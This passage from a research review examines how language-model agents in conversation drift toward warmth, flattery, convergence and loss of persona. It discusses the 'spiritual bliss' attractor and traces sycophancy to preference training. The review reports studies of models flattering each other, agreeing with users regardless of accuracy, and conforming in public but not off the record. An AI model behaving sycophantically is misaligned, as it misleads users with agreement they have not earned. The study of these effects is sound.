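Claude Haiku moved least, with an average α of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although it had only one partner. Claude's partners moved further toward Claude than Claude moved toward them in all five pairings, but the difference in the pairing with Qwen was within the margin of error.

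Part of this apparent movement may be random variation. The reference point $s_A$ comes from a sample of self-play conversations, and a rerun on the same topic would have ended elsewhere in the model's region. A new conversation tends to end closer to the middle of that region than $s_A$ does, and on average this counts as movement toward the partner even when the partner has no effect. Ko and Geiping compare sideways movement with a baseline for ordinary variation, but they report no such baseline for α.

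The judge's scores are easier to interpret. The table shows how much each model changed its partners compared with the partners' self-play. The last column compares how much the partners' positive tone rose from early to late turns.

| Model | Partners' flattery | Partners' positive tone | Rise in partners' positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +0.116 | +0.045 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.097 | +0.051 | +0.116 |
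| GPT-4o mini | +0.080 | +0.131 | +0.048 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.020 | −0.192 | −0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.040 | −0.176 | −0.169 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.041 | −0.206 | −0.343 |

The models that flattered most also drew more flattery from their partners. Grok, Nemotron and Claude lowered positive tone more than the other three models raised it. Claude mainly passed on another habit, commenting on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude remarked that the two agents had slipped from debating into solving problems together and asked whether they had tested their consensus. Gemini praised the insight and began making similar remarks.

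Ko and Geiping illustrate the transfer of flattery with a debate about school uniforms between Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Gemini opened with mild appreciation, GPT-4o mini returned it, and by the later turns they were exchanging near-identical compliments. The debate is a vivid example of tone drift, but it is weak evidence of transfer because both models generally flatter about equally and GPT-4o mini ended up with much the same tone when it talked to a copy of itself. The table is better evidence because it compares each partner with its own self-play.

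### Warmer tone without a change of position

After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each agent to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. In mixed-play, the stances of Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move toward the middle of the scale, whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Tone and stance changed together in the models whose tone became most positive, but the debates don't show whether one caused the other.

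Grok behaved differently. By the end of its conversations, its messages on average expressed partial agreement with the ones they answered, but its questionnaire stances stayed strong, and supporters and opposers remained apart. An agent can express agreement without changing its stance if it agrees only with a narrow point or about something other than the proposal. The conversations kept drifting from their opening topic, so the last few messages may have had little to do with the proposal in the questionnaire.

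Ko and Geiping add that the messages of Grok's supporters and opposers became similar in the embedding space while their stances stayed apart. Similar embeddings therefore shouldn't be read as agreement, and embeddings are poor at distinguishing "for" from "against" in any case. The similarity also doesn't show that Grok and its partners began to write alike, since Grok's final messages were at most about 12% closer to its partners' than in self-play. The word overlap between consecutive turns rose only from roughly 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude, compared with 0.67–0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron.

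A warm transcript is therefore weak evidence that opponents have compromised. Qian's committees also support this conclusion, since their agents rarely changed their answers even under friendly instructions.

When the models were not assigned sides, Grok leaned toward supporting the proposals and Claude Haiku leaned slightly against them. Neither became steadily more extreme. If agreeable replies always reinforced the view an agent already held, their stances should have drifted toward the ends of the scale.

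### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The most extreme rise in warmth comes from conversations with no topic and no sides. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. It describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that appeared when two copies of the model talked freely. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbols and very few words. In one transcript quoted in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a reply consists of a folded-hands emoji and the bracketed words "Silence" and "Perfect stillness".

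In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls that basically all of them took this path, turning to consciousness almost immediately. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes the system card, which describes the pattern as "remarkably strong and unexpected" and says it emerged without intentional training. The article also reports that in a variation where the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after expressing gratitude but before anything that looked like bliss.

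Later Claude models often end up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). The Haiku result matches the habit that Ko and Geiping found in debates. The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier figure of over 90%, because a conversation can pass through all three stages while its main topic is something else.

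*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the pattern in models from several companies. The researchers told two copies of a model that they had "complete freedom to explore any topic" and let them exchange 60 messages. They ran five of these conversations for each of seven models. A judge model placed each conversation in one of six phases, from first greetings to "symbolic compression", and the last two phases counted as bliss.

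| Usually reached bliss | Mostly stayed in earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

The models in the left column reached a positive tone within the first half of the conversation and kept it. The pattern is not limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. The team did not run these conversations with the two strongest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the results don't show how they would behave.

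The phase labels need some caution. Two agents that keep saying goodbye also write short, repetitive messages, which a judge could mistake for symbolic compression. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore accepted the last phase only if the conversation had shown gratitude or spiritual themes for some time beforehand. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that reach the state, and the report doesn't compare the judge's labels with those of human readers.

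Long conversations can become as repetitive as the blissful ones without becoming any warmer. In one that did not reach bliss, two copies of Grok followed an imaginary court case through hearing after hearing and kept opening their messages with the same words. In another, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano ended up discussing the layout of a document.

The opening also mattered, at least for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the same instructions, all five of its conversations that began with "Hello!" reached bliss, while none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe bliss as a state that models reach from different starting points, but these conversations suggest that not every starting point allows it. A debate or a work assignment may likewise keep agents from reaching bliss, even if their messages become friendlier.

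The warmth also carried over into later answers. After a conversation, the team gave the agents a psychological questionnaire with statements such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe". Six models rated the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive than they had without the conversation. The open-ended instruction alone caused part of this shift, and conversations that didn't reach bliss also raised most of the scores. In Grok's debates, the tone changed but the stance on a particular policy didn't. General attitudes may be easier to shift than positions on specific policies.

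### Does each reply amplify the last?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to a chain of AI-made copies of an image, which often ends in a grotesque caricature. On this explanation, each agent answers a friendly message with a slightly friendlier one. The steps can be too small to notice in a single reply. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average rise from 0.156 to 0.479 over about 18 turns is only 0.018 per turn. Small biases in stance add up over rounds in the same way.

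Amplification could also explain why models drift toward different styles. Claude Haiku begins by qualifying its partner's claims and ends by analysing the conversation, while Nemotron begins with confident assertions and ends with slogans. Each seems to exaggerate a habit it had from the start. If so, only models that already lean toward warmth, perhaps because of their training, would become steadily warmer.

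But agents may also become warmer because they have run out of things to say. Two people who finish a discussion thank each other and leave, but agents in these experiments have to keep replying until the last turn. The judge's scores fit this explanation well. The share of purely social or transitional content in messages rose from 1.5% in the early turns to 51% in the late ones for GPT-4o mini, from 2.5% to 43% for Gemini, and only from 3% to 11% for Grok. Running out of things to say would also explain why Claude models that could leave the conversation did so before they reached bliss.

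Repetition probably helps keep a conversation in its current state. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to be helpful or pleasant. Given one opening sentence and no instructions, the models fell into a loop within 25 turns in 35 of 50 conversations. One loop was a list of local shops and offices that the writer liked to visit. Loops can therefore form without training for pleasant answers, although such training may affect what they contain. Maiti and colleagues did not measure tone, so their experiment does not show whether base models also become warmer.

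These explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | If replies amplify the last message | If agents have run out of things to say |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the tone of the last message | The reply is slightly warmer than whatever it answers | The reply's tone depends mainly on how much is left to discuss |
| Pair an agent with a scripted partner that stays neutral | Warmth doesn't build up | The agent still becomes warmer once the topic is exhausted |
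| Insert a cool message late in the conversation | The tone drops, then climbs back gradually | The tone recovers almost at once |
| Introduce a new topic halfway through | The tone stays warm | The tone cools until that topic is exhausted too |

None of these teams ran such experiments, but the mixed-play debates are close to the experiment with a neutral partner. When a model debated Grok instead of its own copy, its positive tone rose by 0.34 less on average, and with Nemotron by 0.40 less. These differences are about as large as the entire rise for GPT-4o mini or Gemini in ordinary conversation. So the partner clearly matters, and the length of the conversation alone can't explain the rise in positive tone.

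This still doesn't show amplification. Grok rebuts more than the other models, so its partners may have had more left to argue about. Agents that only matched their partner's tone would also stay cool with a cool partner, but matching alone can't make two agents warmer than both were at the start. To separate matching from amplification, researchers would have to measure how the tone of a reply depends on the tone of the message it answers. Ko and Geiping scored every message in their debates, so a first estimate might need no new conversations. But only an experiment that changes the tone and nothing else could rule out the effect of the messages' content.

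## Whether assigned personas hold

Researchers give agents opposing personas in order to create disagreement. The strongest claim about these groups is that the effort is wasted, because agents converge whatever characters they play. But a persona can fail in three different ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Take an agent that plays a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical:

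- It may abandon its stance and come to support subsidies for electric cars.
- It may lose its character's voice, so that it still opposes subsidies but writes like a policy consultant.
- It may never have differed from the other agents. If the mechanic and an enthusiastic early buyer give the same answers before they read each other's messages, they have no disagreement to lose.

### Early evidence of drift

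In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between Republican and Democratic personas about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The main experiments used GPT-3.5. Each agent had a backstory with its party's views, and it rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every cycle of replies. A third, "default" agent was told only "You are an American", and the team used its ratings to estimate the model's own leaning.

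The default agent held its position while the partisans moved toward it, mostly in the first cycle. The default agent leaned toward the Democrats on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans moved the most. Ordinary influence from the other two speakers does not seem to fully explain this drift, because the partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, and Republicans became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans. If two Republicans merely influenced each other, their average position over many debates should have stayed the same.

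The team also trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent. The default agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the training could change. Agents with unchanged backstories also shifted to the Republican side, so the same persona can produce different views on different models. This is weaker evidence about drift during a debate, because a model trained on Republican answers may start further to the right.

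In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. Some groups collaborated, while others debated with instructions to stand firm and keep their personas.

Those instructions seemed to backfire. Agents presented themselves as another nationality in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaborative ones. After a debate, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's earlier answer nor anything an agent had proposed, compared with 8.85% after collaboration.

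Other results from the same experiment are less clear. The agent that opened a discussion often departed from its private answer before anyone else had spoken, apparently because it knew which nationalities were taking part. It did so less often in debates than in collaborations, so the debate instruction to stand firm may have helped. Random variation could also explain many of the unexpected private answers. Even in debates where all five agents had started with the same answer, 29% gave a different one afterwards. Without a control in which agents answer twice without debating, it is hard to tell how much the debate contributed to these changes.

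### Committed personas with and without peers

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did run such a control. In their most direct test of whether personas hold, ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Five personas were firmly in favour, including a climate scientist who sees subsidies as a moral necessity, and five were firmly against, including the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending on principle. No agent started beyond ±0.7 on the scale from −1 to +1, so all had room to become more extreme.

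The team tested five models this way and measured stances with its six-item questionnaire. "Movement" in the table is the average distance between an agent's first and last stance.

| Model | Final dispersion: discussion | Final dispersion: no discussion | Movement: discussion | Movement: no discussion | On assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
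| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Without peers, every agent of every model stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds. In discussion, the agents of gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash stayed in two separate camps, and gpt-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from an average of +0.67 to +0.91. The two camps of claude-sonnet-5 agents moved closer together, but almost all of the agents kept their side. The assigned sides did not hold for gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.

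The claim that agents converge regardless of persona is therefore false for at least two of these models. It also failed for Gemma-4-12B in Simhi and colleagues' debates, where most pairs that initially disagreed still disagreed after ten rounds.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) restaged the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit, with language-model agents as the twelve jurors. The dissenting juror was recognisable but failed to persuade the others, and the most common outcome was a hung jury. Only Llama-4-Scout produced a verdict. The hung juries suggest that the models weren't simply retelling the film's plot, which ends in an acquittal.

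Even in the models whose personas did not hold, most agents did not change sides. At the end, 60% of claude-opus-5 agents were still on their assigned side and 20% had crossed to the other. The remaining 20% presumably finished at exactly zero, the score for an evenly balanced set of answers. Much of the fall in dispersion therefore came from agents that moderated their views.

Some of that moderation occurred without peers. The claude-opus-5 agents moved by 0.26 on average without a discussion and by 0.51 with one, so about half of the movement might have happened anyway. The other half could come from writing arguments as well as from reading them. The paper calls committed personas "intrinsically stable", which is true of the side they take but not of how strongly they take it.

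Agents may also conform only in public. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared the stances that two debating agents took in public and off the record. Each agent's stances mostly matched across the two settings when the relationship described to the agents reinforced their personas. When the relationship encouraged them to align, one of the two agents more often took opposite positions in public and off the record. Public-only conformity is a less likely explanation for the claude-opus-5 result, because the agents' peers never saw the questionnaire answers.

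### Convergence without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tested milder personas, whose starting stances were evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8. This group included moderates as well as people with strong views, and its initial dispersion was 0.47. All six models ended with a lower dispersion after discussion, which looks like support for universal convergence. The no-discussion control changes that interpretation:

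| Model | Final dispersion: discussion | Final dispersion: no discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

The stances of claude-opus-5 agents converged from 0.47 to 0.14 even though they never read a message from anyone else. So convergence alone doesn't prove social influence.

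Without the control, a before-and-after comparison can also understate the discussion's influence. For gpt-4.1, dispersion fell by only 0.13 during the discussion, but it rose among agents that answered alone, so the discussion lowered final dispersion by 0.26 relative to the control. For claude-sonnet-5, agents moved closer together during the discussion, but agents that answered alone moved even closer.

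A small difference in the last column doesn't rule out influence, because the claude-opus-5 agents could have clustered around one position when alone and a different one in discussion.

A good mathematical fit doesn't establish that agents influenced each other. Of several standard equations fitted to the discussions, the Friedkin-Johnsen averaging model fitted claude-opus-5 best in all five runs. But the claude-opus-5 agents converged just as much when they had no peers' opinions to average.

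The committed personas held much better than the milder ones in some models. Groups of gemini-3.7-flash ended at 0.71 with the committed personas and 0.21 with the milder ones. The wording of the personas probably contributed. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) varied how stubborn an agent was told to be, from very open-minded to "very set in your view and rarely change it". From the least to the most stubborn setting, the probability that one exchange changed the agent's opinion on remote work fell from 0.64 to 0.33 for DeepSeek, from 0.78 to 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.72 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini. Agents told to change their view rarely still did so in a third to half of exchanges, although the changes were smaller.

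The distance between agents' opinions may also have mattered. In the same study, agents were most likely to change their opinions when the other agent's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away on a scale from −1 to +1. At the maximum distance of 2, the probability of a change was only 0.08 to 0.24, depending on the model. In the group with milder personas, every agent starts with some peers at the most persuasive distance. The committed group has a wide gap in the middle, so agents have fewer moderate opponents who could persuade them to change sides.

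### Group labels and the limits of the experiment

In another condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents with the milder personas a group identity. Each agent received a label that matched its initial stance and a description of what its group stood for, and it gave more weight to members of its own group. Agents could also switch groups.

All six models ended with higher dispersion than in ordinary discussion. It rose from 0.34 to 0.58 for gpt-4.1 and from 0.36 to 0.47 for claude-sonnet-5, and by less for claude-opus-5 (0.16 to 0.26), gpt-5.6-sol (0.12 to 0.19), claude-sonnet-4-5 (0.08 to 0.14) and gemini-3.7-flash (0.21 to 0.23). Because the condition combined several changes, it doesn't show whether the labels themselves mattered or the agents paid less attention to the other side.

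The paper describes the gpt-4.1 result as outright polarisation, since dispersion rose above its initial value of 0.47. But gpt-4.1 agents had reached a dispersion of 0.60 without a discussion or a group identity, so the labels may only have stopped the discussion from pulling these agents together. When all agents started at zero with neutral personas, no model polarised.

The team repeated the ordinary discussion with a second issue, a four-day working week. The models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but gpt-4.1 groups ended at 0.21, compared with 0.34 on the first issue. Both issues are economic policies, and each result rests on three to five conversations, with three for claude-opus-5 with committed personas. Each group contained copies of a single model, so the results don't show how these models behave in groups that mix models.

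Evidence from other tasks is a reason not to treat yielding as a fixed trait of a model. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) is consistent with such a trait in gpt-5.6-sol, which made far fewer stubborn moves in consensus games than other models did. For Claude Opus 5, the evidence conflicts. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents represented different personas in a discussion about a shared budget. The final budget was closer to a persona's own preference when its agent was based on Claude Opus 5 than when it was based on any of four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps Claude Opus 5 yields when it debates as a character but presses harder when it negotiates for someone else. In the same study, personas had more influence if they told their agents to be less cooperative, so the instructions matter as well as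 the model.

### Losing the character's voice

An agent can keep its stance but stop sounding like its character. The reverse happened in Reza's debates, where the personas' styles of reasoning stayed distinct even as their final statements became more similar.

In a simulated conversation from *SPASM* (2026), an agent playing a client asked the agent playing its adviser on the third turn, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", which is a question for the adviser to ask. Ten turns later, the client was comforting the adviser with "I'm here for you." The paper suggests that one slip can set a pattern that both agents then continue. Its remedy is to rewrite the conversation history from each agent's point of view, so that an agent is less likely to treat the other's way of speaking as its own.

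Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied whether agents kept their assigned roles in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them about transactions. Agents dropped their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject. The rate was still 32.8% for advanced reasoning models, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it. The problem appeared once conversations reached seven or more turns. Requiring agents to reply in a structured format reduced the rate to 9%.

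Abandoning a role is more serious than changing style, because a buyer that adopts the seller's role may also stop pursuing a low price. *Point of Order* (2025) measured whether a reader model could identify which persona was speaking, which is closer to a test of voice. Recognisability changed by an average of 0.128 between early and late turns when agents had only a written persona, and by 0.080 after extra training. The trained agents often became easier to recognise as the simulation went on.

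An earlier study suggests that a written persona is not a reliable remedy. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had designed to bring strangers closer together. After every twelve questions, the agents completed questionnaires with 40 measures of personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The team counted a measure as stable if it did not change significantly.

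In the first part of the study, the agents had no assigned persona. Llama-3.1-8B was stable on 23 measures, but the 70B and 405B versions were stable on only 6 and 7. The larger models tended to invent memories and feelings, which then became part of the conversation they were reading. Small models often declined to answer personal questions and explained that they were an AI, which makes the 8B model's stability less impressive.

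Choi and colleagues then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most. With outgoing, goal-oriented personas, the number of stable measures fell from 5 to 2 for GPT-4o and rose from 7 to 16 for Llama-3.1-405B. With sensitive, empathetic personas, GPT-4o had 6 stable measures and Llama had 10. However, the runs with personas used only ten conversations per group, half as many as the others. A smaller sample makes a change of the same size less likely to be statistically significant, which could account for part of Llama's apparent improvement.

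### Personas that behave alike from the start

Some personas fail to make agents differ even at the start. When Simhi and colleagues gave two agents opposed personas, more than half of the Ministral and Qwen pairs agreed before exchanging any messages.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, which they call persona collapse, in agents that did not talk to each other. They built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics and personality, and gave them to eight models. The agents completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves. The team compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

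Each simulated population was measured on three properties. Coverage is the share of human respondents whose answers are similar to those of at least one agent. Uniformity shows whether the agents spread out evenly or gather in clusters. Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary.

No model matched people on all three measures, and adding more personas barely helped. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, had a complexity of 22.3 but a coverage of only 0.06, so its answers were varied but didn't resemble people's.

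The team also counted how many answer options a population effectively uses:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of agents that choose option c. E is 1 if all agents give the same answer and 5 if they use all five options equally. Averaged over the questionnaire, E was 3.69 for people and 3.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was only 1.36 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to play literary characters, which chose the neutral middle option for 83.7% of its answers. The extra training therefore made the personas' answers more alike.

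Part of the clustering may come from the design. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, whereas people vary continuously. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would still produce some clusters.

The same problem affects the finding that models exaggerate personality. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. The paper compares this with ordinary differences between human groups, usually 0.1 to 0.5, but those groups were not selected for high or low levels of the trait. If a trait is normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4 within-group standard deviations. By that comparison, the model exaggerates the difference roughly threefold.

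In the moral dilemmas, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. That could be a sign of collapse, but the team also told agents to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer". The dilemmas asked whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong, and people's answers to that may not split along political lines. The team had no human answers to check this against.

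Averaged over the eight models, agents mentioned their gender in 89% of the self-introductions and their country in 86%, but their age in only 30% and their social class in 23%. A simulated town could therefore seem diverse in nationality while its rich and poor residents sounded much the same.

These results may not carry over to groups with committed personas. A persona description can specify a position, such as opposing public spending on principle, whereas a list of 26 attributes leaves the model to infer one. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test any general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a small pilot study, personas did create differences, raising a measure of perspective diversity before discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7. During the discussion, the agents came to weigh reasons more similarly, but their preferences didn't move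 closer together.

Differences between personas may have little effect on how well a group performs. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a set of 20 personas and found no significant effect of a group's mix of personas on its performance. The paper suggests that agents need a persona to tell themselves apart, but that any persona will do. The test could have missed a modest effect, however.

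### Labels that change who yields

A persona can also influence an agent in ways its designer didn't intend. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, wrote the agents' first messages in advance and swapped the personas attached to them. In one task, two agents with different answers tried to solve a difficult science question. In the other, one agent tried to change another's mind about a social or political claim. The researchers removed claims about gender and race, so the personas' gender and race should have made no difference.

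Persona labels affected how agents behaved in GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. An agent without a persona was on average 6.7 percentage points more likely to yield to a message with the most trusted label than to one with the least trusted. In the persuasion task, White personas on GPT-4o succeeded 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than any other racial group. Labels also affected how firmly agents kept their own position, with an average range of 4.7 points.

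Agents usually yielded more to a peer with the same persona. On Gemini-1.5-Pro, agents in the persuasion task yielded in 46.0% of cases when their peer had the same racial persona, compared with 33.7% across all pairings. On the science questions, the same model showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

These biases persisted over five rounds and in larger groups. On DeepSeek-V3, Black personas persuaded White personas more often than the reverse, and the gap grew from 20 percentage points in the first round to 24 in the fifth. If all the supporters of a policy in a debate are women and all the opponents are men, a shift toward support could therefore come partly from the gender labels. Running the same debate with the labels swapped would show how much of the shift they caused.

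## Where the biases come from

Four causes could explain why agents converge, drift and grow warmer: training on human preferences, a positive slant in the text that models learn from, the use of copies of one model, and the growing record of the conversation. These causes can act together, but each can be tested differently. If preference training is responsible, a model should behave differently before and after it. A positive slant in the training text should already show in an agent's first message. If using copies of one model is responsible, the effect should be weaker in groups that mix models. If the conversation record is responsible, the effect should vary with the record's length or content.

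### Training on human preferences

Companies turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree. In two-agent conversations, the partner's messages often appear where a user's normally would, so the assistant could learn to agree with users and then agree with its partner too.

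The main early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between replies, and used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. However, no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful replies.

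The team then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive replies, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

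Optimising replies for this preference model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's preferences and repeated the user's mistakes. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from another model reduced how often replies repeated the user's mistakes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

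Agreement is often the right response, and a study that counts all of it as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore scored both how far a reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared the replies that people preferred with the ones they rejected:

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
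|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study diverse values. Models trained on different preference data could therefore learn to agree to different degrees.

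Preference training could still cause sycophancy even if human choices favour it only weakly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from neutral preference data, depending on which teacher model generated the data. Automated judges may also contribute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when trained with criteria that suppressed those values. The team chose values likely to have this effect, so the typical increase is probably smaller.

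The most direct test compares a base model with the version trained to follow instructions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, using scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The instruction-tuned version conformed less than the base model in all four families, by a large margin for Gemma and Llama and a small one for Mistral and Qwen, which conformed little to begin with.

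This result is the opposite of what the preference-training explanation predicts for conformity. A base model continues patterns, so after several lines that all choose B, it is likely to choose B too, even without preference training. However, the scripted peers gave no arguments, and the experiment didn't measure warmth or changes of stance over a conversation.

No published study seems to have compared base and instruction-tuned versions of a model in live multi-agent conversation, so we can't tell how much of the drift in ordinary agent groups comes from instruction tuning. Maiti and colleagues connected base models to each other but didn't measure tone.

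Further training can reduce convergence. In *DEBATE* (2025), the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.34 in groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents, compared with 0.10 in human groups. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example texts, the drop among the agents was only 0.06, slightly less than among people.

### Positivity in the training text

Human writing leans positive. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) cites evidence that positive emotion words are more frequent than negative ones across languages, even though bad events typically affect people more than good ones. A model that learns to predict this writing could pick up the same bias without any preference training.

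The training text's slant toward positive words explains a constant level of positivity better than a rise, because the slant doesn't change as two agents exchange messages. A rise requires something else to hold the tone down at first and then weaken. An instruction to argue could do this by making the opening cool. The tone would then climb toward the model's usual level, much as a stance can be pulled toward a fixed value. The training text may help set that level, but it doesn't explain why the effect of the opening fades. If this account is right, an agent that starts warmer than its usual level should cool down. Experiments could easily test this.

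Marks and Vollberg provide some evidence that the positive slant exists before preference training. They asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 to +50, with each rating in a separate prompt. Eight of nine trained models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in this task. The base version of Llama-3.1-405B showed the same asymmetry, with fitted ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. They call this result preliminary because they tested only one base model, with older prompts, and the provider withdrew it before they could repeat the experiment.

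The asymmetry mostly weakened or disappeared when the models could compare several outcomes. A longer context therefore doesn't automatically make a model more positive, although ratings of small bets are very different from the tone of a debate.

Models don't make every text more positive. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts. The rewritten English texts were more negative than the originals, while the German ones were much more positive. An instruction to strengthen an argument may favour sharper wording, which can outweigh any general slant towards positivity.

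The training text also explains differences between models poorly. Companies probably train on much of the same public writing, yet positive tone rose steeply in GPT-4o mini's debates and hardly at all in Grok's. Bian and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were less positive than others also suggests that the differences come from later training.

### Copies with the same leanings

Copies of one model that have no personas and read the same conversation assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, so only random variation can make them disagree. Even without influencing each other, two copies that each choose A 70% of the time will agree in 58% of cases. If one of them is paired instead with a model that chooses A only 20% of the time, the two will agree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases. Groups of copies should therefore agree more often than mixed groups, and different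 models should settle on different answers.

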